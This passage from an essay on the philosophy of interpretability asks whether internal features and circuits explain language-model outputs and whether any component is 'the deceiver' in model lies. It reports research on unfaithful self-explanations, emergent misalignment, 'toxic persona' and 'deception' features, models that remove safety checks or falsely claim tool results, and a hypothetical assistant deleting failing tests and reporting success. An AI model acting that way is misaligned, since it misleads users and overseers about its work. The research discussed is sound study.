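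| Asks a dangerous question when something else has calmed him | He still has his reason to change the subject | He changes the subject less often |

The friend can partly adjust his predictions. He might say that a calm man minds the truth less, or that the patient has grown wary of any question that sounds dangerous. He would find it harder to explain why a man who was trying to avoid the truth went straight to it by an unfamiliar route. If the patient did this repeatedly, the doctor would have learned something about how the patient works that the friend didn't know. The friend might still be right that the patient dreads the truth, since the dread could have set up the habit.

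If the patient instead swerved at the first question on such a route, a simple habit could hardly be the whole explanation. The doctor could say that a censor had understood the question, but without separate evidence of a censor, she would have no reason to prefer this to the friend's view that the patient understood it himself.

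## Do stories about internal components explain a neural network's outputs?

Researchers can record every number inside a neural network, change a few of them, run the network again on the same input and compare the outputs. So if stories about parts ever explain more than a description of the whole, this should be easier to show for a network than for a person.

Most of this research concerns language models, which continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A training procedure adjusted billions of numbers until the continuations were good, and nobody wrote the rules for choosing tokens. Engineers therefore have a complete specification of the network but often can't say how it does a particular task.

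### Activations, features and circuits

A language model consists of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the results of earlier layers. These numbers, called activations, change with the text. The smallest units that produce them are artificial neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

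Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity they associate with a concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate much of Haiku's computation using 30 million features, a few hundred of which are typically active at any one token. To label a feature, they read passages in which it was active.

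A circuit is a set of components, such as features, and the influences among them that lead to an output. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". They also found a direct path from the Dallas features to "Austin".

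A circuit found in this way is only a hypothesis, since the imitation may not work as Haiku does. To test it, the researchers intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, which they had found with a question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". (Researchers call it ablation when they remove a component, and patching or steering when they change one.)

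If we instead ask the model how it got its answer, its reply is another output of the same network, which also needs explaining. The reply may or may not match what happened inside the network.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced what happens when Haiku completes "36+59=". In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Some features respond to the rough size of the numbers and others to their last digits. One is active when Haiku has to add something near 57, and another when it has to add something ending in 9.

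2. On one path, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.

3. On another path, features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

4. The two results combine to give 95. Of the numbers ending in 5, it is the closest to 92.

The estimate can be rough, because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have been enough to identify 95. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), also describes a path of intermediate precision.

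The features in step 3 work like entries in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs something like them. A feature is active when the contributions from its inputs add up to more than some threshold, which we can set at zero. Suppose a single feature responded directly to any two numbers that add up to 5. Let *a*(1) be the contribution of a 1 in first place, *b*(4) that of a 4 in second place, and so on. The feature has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so *a*(1) + *b*(4) and *a*(2) + *b*(3) are both above zero. Their total is then above zero too, and we can regroup it:

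[*a*(1) + *b*(4)] + [*a*(2) + *b*(3)] = [*a*(1) + *b*(3)] + [*a*(2) + *b*(4)]

At least one bracket on the right must also be positive, so the feature is active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature of this kind can't get from two numbers to their sum in one step, and the table provides the intermediate step.

Ameisen and colleagues then suppressed groups of features by setting each feature to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features shut down the last-digit path and left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Haiku confidently answered 98, which is what we would get by replacing the missing 6 with a second 9, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, but Haiku answered 91, so we shouldn't rely too much on the exact digits. Suppressing the features for rough size shut down the estimate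 and left the last digit unchanged.

The table entry for 6 and 9 also turned up in text that doesn't look like a sum. In one case, Haiku had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

This story about parts does well on all four tests. No feature in the early steps can add two-digit numbers, and changing the features changes the answer. The features come from an imitation of Haiku trained on all kinds of text, and the researchers chose their labels before measuring what the interventions did. Nobody who knew only that Haiku was trying to add would have expected that altering an entry in an addition table would change the date Haiku gave for a journal.

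### What Haiku says it did

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The researchers traced the circuit for this longer conversation and found the same features behind the 95 as before.

In the method Haiku described, the tens digit has to wait for the carry. In the circuit, the estimate doesn't wait for the last digit, and it survived when the researchers shut down the last-digit path. The method Haiku described also has no step that produces anything near 92. (The answer of 98 is no help in deciding between the two, because 9 + 9 carries a 1 as well.)

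Haiku's account correctly proves that 36 + 59 is 95, but it is wrong about how Haiku got there. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process that made its answers more accurate. If so, there is no reason to expect its explanations to match its methods. The case is a little like that of P.S., who said he had chosen the shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

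A model's account of its reasoning can also be right. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the circuit showed it doing that. Its account was less accurate when it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and the user suggested a final answer of 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku wrote down 0.8 as the cosine, and the circuit showed that it had worked backwards from the 4. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this partly by changing the suggested answer. The written working changed to match, whereas in the square-root problem Haiku always reached the right answer. Changing the suggested answer doesn't require looking inside the network.

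A story about components sometimes adds detail to a correct description of the whole. Haiku wrote a couplet that rhymed "rabbit" with "grab it", so we could fairly say that it was aiming at a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed these features there, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead, and the same kind of change had no effect at any other token. We couldn't have learned where in the text to change Haiku's aim just from knowing that it was aiming at a rhyme. The researchers then injected features for a chosen word into 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated.

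### What the method misses

The researchers picked out these successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even in those cases they capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

One reason is that the imitation is imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the corresponding parts of a smaller, 18-layer model with the imitation, the most likely next token stayed the same in only about half of their test cases. To study a particular prompt, they make up the difference with correction terms that nobody can interpret. For a garbled request to write malicious software, these terms made up almost everything active on the request.

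The method also doesn't explain how a network selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it correctly chose (B), 1945. The circuit showed little more than that features for the option B led to the answer "B", which is about as informative as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. They had to investigate by hand to find other features that were active on the correct option and affected the answer.

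Lindsey and colleagues' interventions are cruder than their circuits. They usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also set features in the imitation to negative values, which is an extreme change because those features are never negative in ordinary use. Some of the predicted effects on other features are guaranteed, because the procedure fixes activations in the layers where it makes the change. They therefore give most weight to effects on the model's actual output, such as the change from 1995 to 1998.

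### Representations that a model can report

Although Haiku's account of its addition was mistaken, another Anthropic study suggests that a language model can report some of what happens inside it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) takes the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that most of what the brain does is unconscious, and that we can talk and reason about only the small part that the brain makes available to many of its processes at once.

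To look for something similar in a language model, they asked which activity in the middle layers tends to make the model say a particular word, now or later. For each layer they computed

*J* = the average of ∂(final-layer state) / ∂(state at this layer),

which measures how much a small change at that layer shifts the final one. They averaged over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts, so that what remains is a general tendency to say a word rather than its use in one context. Multiplying a state by *J* and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the output.

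Gurnee and colleagues picked out these representations by the words they tend to produce, so the model's ability to put them into words follows from how they were chosen. The researchers also found that the same representations matter for reasoning. Without that finding, "workspace" would only be a new name for whatever a model can report. When they suppressed the representations, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it didn't write out.

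They also tested a prediction that someone with only a description of the model's behaviour would have been unlikely to make. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say something in one situation should affect what it does in another. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

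Perhaps Haiku gets its addition wrong because the estimate and the last digit are outside its workspace, but the study doesn't establish that. The technique mainly finds concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it finds little that is interpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that language models share the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the study, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the Anthropic team was still revising its report during their exchanges, partly in response to their questions.

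### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for a good circuit pick out just one explanation. They trained small networks on simple logical tasks so they could list and check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several fitted, and a single algorithm could fit in different parts of the network.

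A made-up network shows how this can happen. It has to output "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. It has four units, one for each of the conditions "at least one", "first only", "second only" and "both". Each unit outputs 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds the first three outputs, subtracts the fourth, and outputs "yes" if the total is above 0.5.

| Switches on | At least one | Both | First only | Second only | Total | Total from the first two units | Total from the last two units |
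|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher keeps only the first two units, finds that the network gets every answer right, and concludes that it checks for at least one switch being on and rules out both being on. Her colleague keeps only the last two, also finds that the network gets every answer right, and concludes that it checks for each switch being on alone.

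The researchers can learn more by removing one unit from the complete network. Without "both", the network wrongly outputs "yes" when both switches are on, which the colleague wouldn't have expected. If they remove "at least one" instead, its outputs are all still correct, which the first researcher wouldn't have expected. So each circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but neither is a correct account of the whole network, which uses all four units.

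Some of the competing explanations therefore describe redundant mechanisms, and researchers should say that the network uses both. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths for almost every prompt they investigated. Other explanations may differ only in wording. For example, we can describe a low value of "both" as "at least one switch is off", and the network still does the same thing. But rewording doesn't account for cases where different algorithms pass the same causal tests, which Méloux and colleagues also found.

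They ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. It may be enough for an explanation to let people predict and control the network, though anyone who wants more may need stricter standards. It is also hard to tell how far their results apply to large models, which have more components from which to build rival circuits but also do more things that a circuit has to get right.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

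Researchers who start from an algorithm must also work out which activations correspond to its parts. Suppose one of them thinks that a network carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59. Once she has identified the activations that she thinks stand for the carry, she can run the network on 31 + 52, where the carry is 0, and copy those activations into the run on 36 + 59. If they do stand for the carry, the answer should drop from 95 to 85.

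*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, this method will match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always leave the network in different internal states, which allows the map to work like a codebook. The codebook lists "carry 1" next to the state that 36 + 59 produces, because whoever compiled it did the sum. To set the carry to 0, the map swaps in a state that leads to the answer 85, so the network passes the test even though the carrying is done in the codebook.

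They also tried this on language models with random, untrained weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". An untrained model can't do this, but with a powerful enough map the researchers got perfect scores for agreement with an algorithm that can. The same method could probably appear to confirm Haiku's claim that it carried the 1, even if the claim were false.

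The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, in which each variable corresponds to a weighted sum of activations. Sutter and colleagues reply that networks may not encode every variable linearly. If we allow more complicated maps, we have no principled way to limit their complexity. Testing a map on new addition problems would expose one that had only memorised the old ones, but a powerful map might pass because it had itself learned to add.

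This is a serious problem for anyone whose main evidence is that an algorithm fits. It is less serious for the addition circuit, because Lindsey and colleagues didn't design their features to match a method of adding. Each feature in their imitation is also only a weighted sum with a threshold, so little calculation could be hidden inside it. They had some freedom in labelling and grouping the features, so it matters that they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

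### What should an explanation achieve?

Philosophers and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains neural networks by their internal components, disagree about whether there is one correct explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think there is. They hold that the steps by which a network computes an output already explain it, and that researchers have to extract this explanation. They call a proposed explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. They also require it to be causal and falsifiable.

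This distinction fits Haiku well. Carrying the 1 gives the same answers as Haiku whenever Haiku adds correctly, but the intermediate steps don't match. Judging a match is difficult because "the sum is near 92" isn't a list of activations, so somebody has to say which activations count. Sutter and colleagues have shown what can happen if there are no limits on that choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also admit that the whole project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

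Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts (*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025). They define a mechanism as parts and activities organised so as to produce something, and point out that biologists describe mechanisms at the level of organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one. Features in a network also vary in how broad they are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active for all of them, only narrower ones. According to Williams and colleagues, we should choose among such divisions by how well they help us understand, predict and change the network.

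A coarse and a fine description of the same thing can probably both be true, as with organs and cells. But the two accounts of how Haiku adds disagree about whether the tens digit depends on a carry, and we can't settle that by saying that each account is useful for something.

Williams and colleagues also suggest separating the pattern of activity inside a network from what it represents. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was a feature for sums ending in 5, because of the numbers that came next in the examples they read. They had found a real pattern but were wrong about what it represented. In arithmetic, they could check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but mistakes of this kind must be much harder to notice when the label is something like "harmful request".

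Williams and colleagues also think that researchers neglect behaviour as evidence about mechanisms. Haiku's mistakes might provide such evidence. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and this kind of mistake always makes the answer too low. If Haiku's rough estimate went wrong while its last digit was right, we would expect to see 105 as well as 85.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. Researchers should ask whether they are looking at the right kind of component, whether the network uses the information found there, what the component does with it, how the components depend on one another, and what stays the same in other conditions or networks. The answers all depend partly on how the researchers measure.

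Hu and colleagues stress that researchers can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Silencing one area of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that area, so the immediate disruption doesn't show that the area is needed for singing. When researchers remove certain components from an artificial neural network, later components also partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

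Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the last digit of Haiku's answers while the estimate stayed near 92, as the features' supposed role implies. If the answers had simply become worse, we would have learned only that the features matter. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in their smaller model, so it isn't peculiar to Haiku. But researchers still don't know exactly how Haiku detects that a journal citation calls for addition, or how it identifies the numbers to add.

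## When a language model deceives, is any component the deceiver?

Haiku gave a false account of how it adds, but nothing suggests that it had the true account and withheld it. Other falsehoods look more like lies. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to answer questions accurately but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. A user asks who won the men's 100 metres in Paris, and the chatbot says it has no information. In another conversation, about American sprinters, it mentions that Noah Lyles won that race. The chatbot could have given the first user the right answer but gave a false one, so we can ask who or what lied.

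There are four main candidates:

- The network, which must store Lyles's win in some form, since it can produce his name.
- The persona, which is the character that the model presents in its text. Here it is a helpful assistant.
- A component, such as a feature that researchers have labelled "deception".
- Nothing. The network continued the text in the way its training favoured, and "lie" is a figure of speech.

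### A character in a text

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) made an early case that the deceiver is the persona. They considered networks trained only to continue text from the internet. Given the start of a script in which an assistant answers questions, such a network continues it as that assistant plausibly would. They held that it is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters. So on their view the network has no beliefs or aims and can't lie, but it can play a character who has beliefs and aims and who lies.

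This lets them distinguish three kinds of falsehood by asking the same question many times. A model that is making things up will give a different answer each time. A model whose training data ends before the 2022 World Cup final will keep saying that France are the champions, because it is playing someone who sincerely believes this. A model playing a dishonest car dealer will fit its lies to what the customer knows, lying about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Someone who posed as each buyer in turn could detect these lies.

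Shanahan and his co-authors warned that further training might blur the line between the network and its characters, and companies now give their chatbots a great deal of it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that the distinction still largely holds. On their account, a network first learns to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Anthropic, where they work, tells the public that "you're talking not to the AI itself but to a character".

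If our only evidence that the Assistant is dishonest is a false statement by the chatbot, then calling the Assistant dishonest just redescribes the falsehood. But Marks and colleagues derive predictions by asking what sort of character would give the response in each training example. When researchers train a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it may start saying on unrelated topics that it wants to harm people or take over the world, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. A programmer who slips security holes into other people's software is probably malicious, so training on such code should make the Assistant more malicious in general. If the users had asked for insecure code, writing it would only be helpful, so the effect should disappear, and it does, although the code is essentially the same.

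Two findings complicate this, the first from Marks and colleagues themselves. They wrote a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide between two tasks, a harmless sum about dice and a plan for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. It wrote the result that led to the dice sum 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many such messages, the same network before its assistant training gave each result about half the time. The later network was writing the user's words, yet the Assistant's preferences affected the outcome. Perhaps the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the network writes, or the network has acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the finding settles the matter.

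Training on bad examples may cause emergent misalignment by damaging a network's ability to keep its characters distinct, rather than by making the Assistant resemble a villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to separate these explanations. Researchers would train a model on harmful examples while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in character as it did before. If the Assistant still became misaligned, the damage couldn't be the whole explanation.

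### "The persona lied, but the network didn't"

This sentence sounds a lot like the division Sartre attacked, in which a person who says something false escapes the charge of lying because a part of him is responsible. But Sartre's paradox arises because the deceiver and the victim are the same person. The chatbot's victim is the user, who can't see inside it, so the chatbot doesn't have to hide anything from itself.

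Sartre's other complaint, that the censor is just another person, is more of a problem. The persona has every ability the chatbot shows in conversation, so it can't explain those abilities the way Dennett's simpler parts could. Marks and colleagues can reply that the persona isn't a part of the network, and is more like a character in a story the network writes. When Iago lies to Othello, Shakespeare isn't lying to anyone, because the audience knows it is watching a play.

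However, the user who asks about the Olympics wants to know who won, not to watch a play. A man who receives real money by writing letters as an invented bank manager can't excuse himself by saying that only the manager lied. Shanahan and colleagues say similarly that if a model with access to email or a bank account cheats someone, that person will hardly feel better for learning that the model was only playing a role.

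The letter-writer is a liar because he uses the character to pursue an aim of his own. "The network didn't lie" is therefore true only if the network has no such aim, and we can't assume that. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views and are unsure which is right. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it is like an operating system, which runs the character and has no purposes. In between, it may have acquired a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play.

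The Olympics chatbot is their example, slightly expanded. Suppose the network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It might learn to play a version of Alice who pretends not to know about the 2024 Olympics, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions them. In the second case neither persona lies, because Bob doesn't know who won and nobody asks Alice. The mechanism that switches between them only has to recognise a topic, which is about as hard as recognising a stolen card at a ticket gate.

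We could test which it is by asking in a single message who won the 100 metres in Paris and who won the men's World Cup in 2022. Alice, if she is pretending, should answer the second question, whereas Bob should fail on both. If it is Bob, "a lie without a liar" is a fair description of the chatbot, but not of the company, which knew that the chatbot could name the winner and trained it to say otherwise.

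### Components with incriminating names

Some researchers have found components whose names suggest they are to blame for a model's bad behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had trained on insecure code or on bad advice in a single field. One version, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

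To find out what had changed, they used a second network that splits GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 that had increased the most. They then added each of these to the original GPT-4o and identified ten that strongly increased misbehaviour while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Adding the strongest one to the original model made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

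They called this feature "toxic persona" for several reasons. In ordinary documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules. When they turned it up, the model wrote like a comic-book villain. To check whether the feature had to do with characters in particular, they compared jailbreaks that give the chatbot a new personality with other prompts. The feature was more active on the personality jailbreak in 96% of random pairings with an ordinary instruction, and in 93% of random pairings with another kind of jailbreak.

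In a smaller study in the same paper, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated, for example by skipping the tests that the code was supposed to pass. The resulting model gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions. But more often than the original GPT-4o, it claimed to have answers that it could only have got with tools it lacked, removed safety checks that were in its way, and made factual claims about events after its training data ended. One of the features active on these tests responded strongly to conversations in which one character lies to or deceives another, and they called it "deception". Adding it to the original GPT-4o increased all three kinds of misbehaviour. Its effect on the false claims about tools was the second largest of any feature they tried.

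In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on four open-weight models. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting single features brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web pages for the kind of text these features came from, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

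In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues started with traits such as "evil" and "sycophancy" and looked for a pattern of activity that went with each. According to Marks and colleagues, adding one of these patterns produces the trait, and both training data and instructions can strengthen or weaken it. The pattern for "evil" was a mixture of narrower features, including ones for insults, conspiracy theories and psychological manipulation. Marks and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Adly Templeton and others, in which features that were active when people in a text were secretive made the Assistant secretive too.

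### What is a "deception" feature a feature of?

Wang and colleagues named their "deception" feature after the conversations that activate it most strongly, in which one character deceives another. The feature may therefore track deception by any speaker, including the Assistant. It may also track talk about deception, or a kind of fiction with many liars.

Steering doesn't settle this. If the feature tracks stories about liars, turning it up should make the network write as if it were in such a story, so the Assistant's next line may well be a lie. The effects that Wang and colleagues report fit this reading quite well. A model that invents a fact about an event after its training data ends isn't concealing the truth, because the truth wasn't in that data. Of the ten features that best controlled emergent misalignment, most have names related to sarcasm or fiction. One is named "first person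 narrative", and it would be implausible to say that a model gave dangerous advice because this feature wanted it to.

We could try to separate the first two readings with new cases:

| Case | If the feature tracks the speaker's own deception | If it tracks talk of deception |
|---|---|---|
| The model accurately summarises a fraud trial | Hardly active | Active |
| The model falsely denies knowing who won in Paris | Active | Hardly active |
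| Researchers suppress the feature and ask for the plot of *Othello* | The summary is correct | The summary may leave out Iago's lies |

Until someone has run tests like these, "it deceived the user because its deception feature was active" explains less than it seems to. It explains a little more than a dormitive virtue would, because Wang and colleagues identified the feature partly from other people's conversations, and they could have found that turning it up did nothing. But most of what it adds comes from the steering experiment, and the sentence would be just as informative if we called the feature by its number.

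The feature may only describe the misbehaviour rather than cause it, since Wang and colleagues found it in models that had already gone wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tries to rule this out by extracting a persona pattern before training any misaligned model. It also compares the effects of this pattern with those of random patterns of matching size. This is sensible, because a hard enough push in any direction might disturb a model's good behaviour. The study also includes a test to separate persona from style, which earlier work had found entangled. A fictional villain has a way of talking as well as a set of aims, and a feature could easily pick up only the way of talking.

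### What would the chatbot have to believe?

To count the chatbot's denial as a lie, we need some idea of what it believed and what it was trying to do. Some people think a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and as a by-product they keep track of the truth about some things. A network might also keep track of the truth, because doing so helps it predict text.

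We can often find out what a person believes by offering her a bet, but a chatbot has no use for the winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the network for something that marks claims as true or false. Suppose we find a pattern in the Olympics chatbot that seems to do this. They set four requirements, which a pattern can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It should generally mark true claims as true, at least on subjects the chatbot has learned about.
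- **Coherence.** If it marks "Lyles won" as true, it should mark "Lyles didn't win" as false.
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way for chemistry as for athletics.
- **Use.** The network should rely on the mark in producing its answers.

If a pattern did well on all four requirements and marked "Lyles won" as true while the chatbot denied knowing, we would have some evidence of a lie. But the requirement of use complicates the case with Bob, because the mark might still be there without affecting Bob's answer. It would then be less clear that the system believes, at that moment, that Lyles won.

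A model can give a false answer that contradicts its beliefs without trying to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are interested in *strategic* deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. They use the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it probably has only the habit. Similarly, a chatbot trained to deny knowledge of the Olympics may have learned to respond that way to the topic without aiming to influence what the user believes.

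Role-play is another difficulty. The instructions in one honesty test cast the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, where there has been an incident that nobody else knows about. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, which the test would count as dishonest. But Gemini also described itself snapping to attention with adrenaline in its veins, so it seems to have treated the test as a fiction-writing exercise. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such instructions, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

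Instructions can also change what a model believes, as far as we can tell from its behaviour. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it didn't hold on to the identity as firmly. They suspect that the first instruction changed its belief about what it was. If so, Gemini was mistaken when it said "I am Qwen", and by Sartre's standard it wasn't lying.

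Smith and colleagues explain why such cases are hard to decide. If we know any two of what an agent believes, wants and does, we can usually work out the third. We can guess what an animal believes from what it does, because we know roughly what animals want. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, and if it only converses, its actions are more text. When the Olympics chatbot contradicts itself, neither statement is obviously the one it believes. With a programming assistant, we can also compare what it said with what it did. For example, it might report that the code passes every test, and we might find that it deleted the tests that failed.

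### What the components explain

Smith and colleagues use Dennett's intentional stance, ascribing beliefs to a system according to how well this predicts what it does. On this view, a model could deceive people without having any component for deception. Smith and colleagues compare such a model to a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program may often win by moving one piece out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent would do well to expect this, but the program may have no component for such attacks, because the search finds each one afresh.

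If the Olympics chatbot deceives anyone, the best candidate for the deceiver is probably the whole system in conversation, since only the whole system says things to people and adjusts to their replies. The features that Wang and colleagues found can't do either. Each is a pattern that can be more or less active, and turning one up affects the model roughly as a change of mood or genre affects a writer.

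The "toxic persona" feature explains something that calling the model a liar does not. Oddly, training a model on bad advice about cars can lead it to recommend robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network had already learned to write as many kinds of character, and that writing as a nasty one makes bad advice about cars more likely. They tested this by adding the feature to GPT-4o without further training. The bad advice in their training examples became easier for the model to predict, while almost all of the good advice became harder. This explains why training on bad advice would strengthen the feature, which also produces the nasty character's other behaviour.

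This explanation doesn't require any component to know the truth and hide it, but it leaves a lot out. The "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes, but it didn't make it get more facts wrong, and it didn't affect false claims about tools the way the "deception" feature did. None of these features explains how a model playing a dishonest car dealer works out which buyer doesn't know the car's age.
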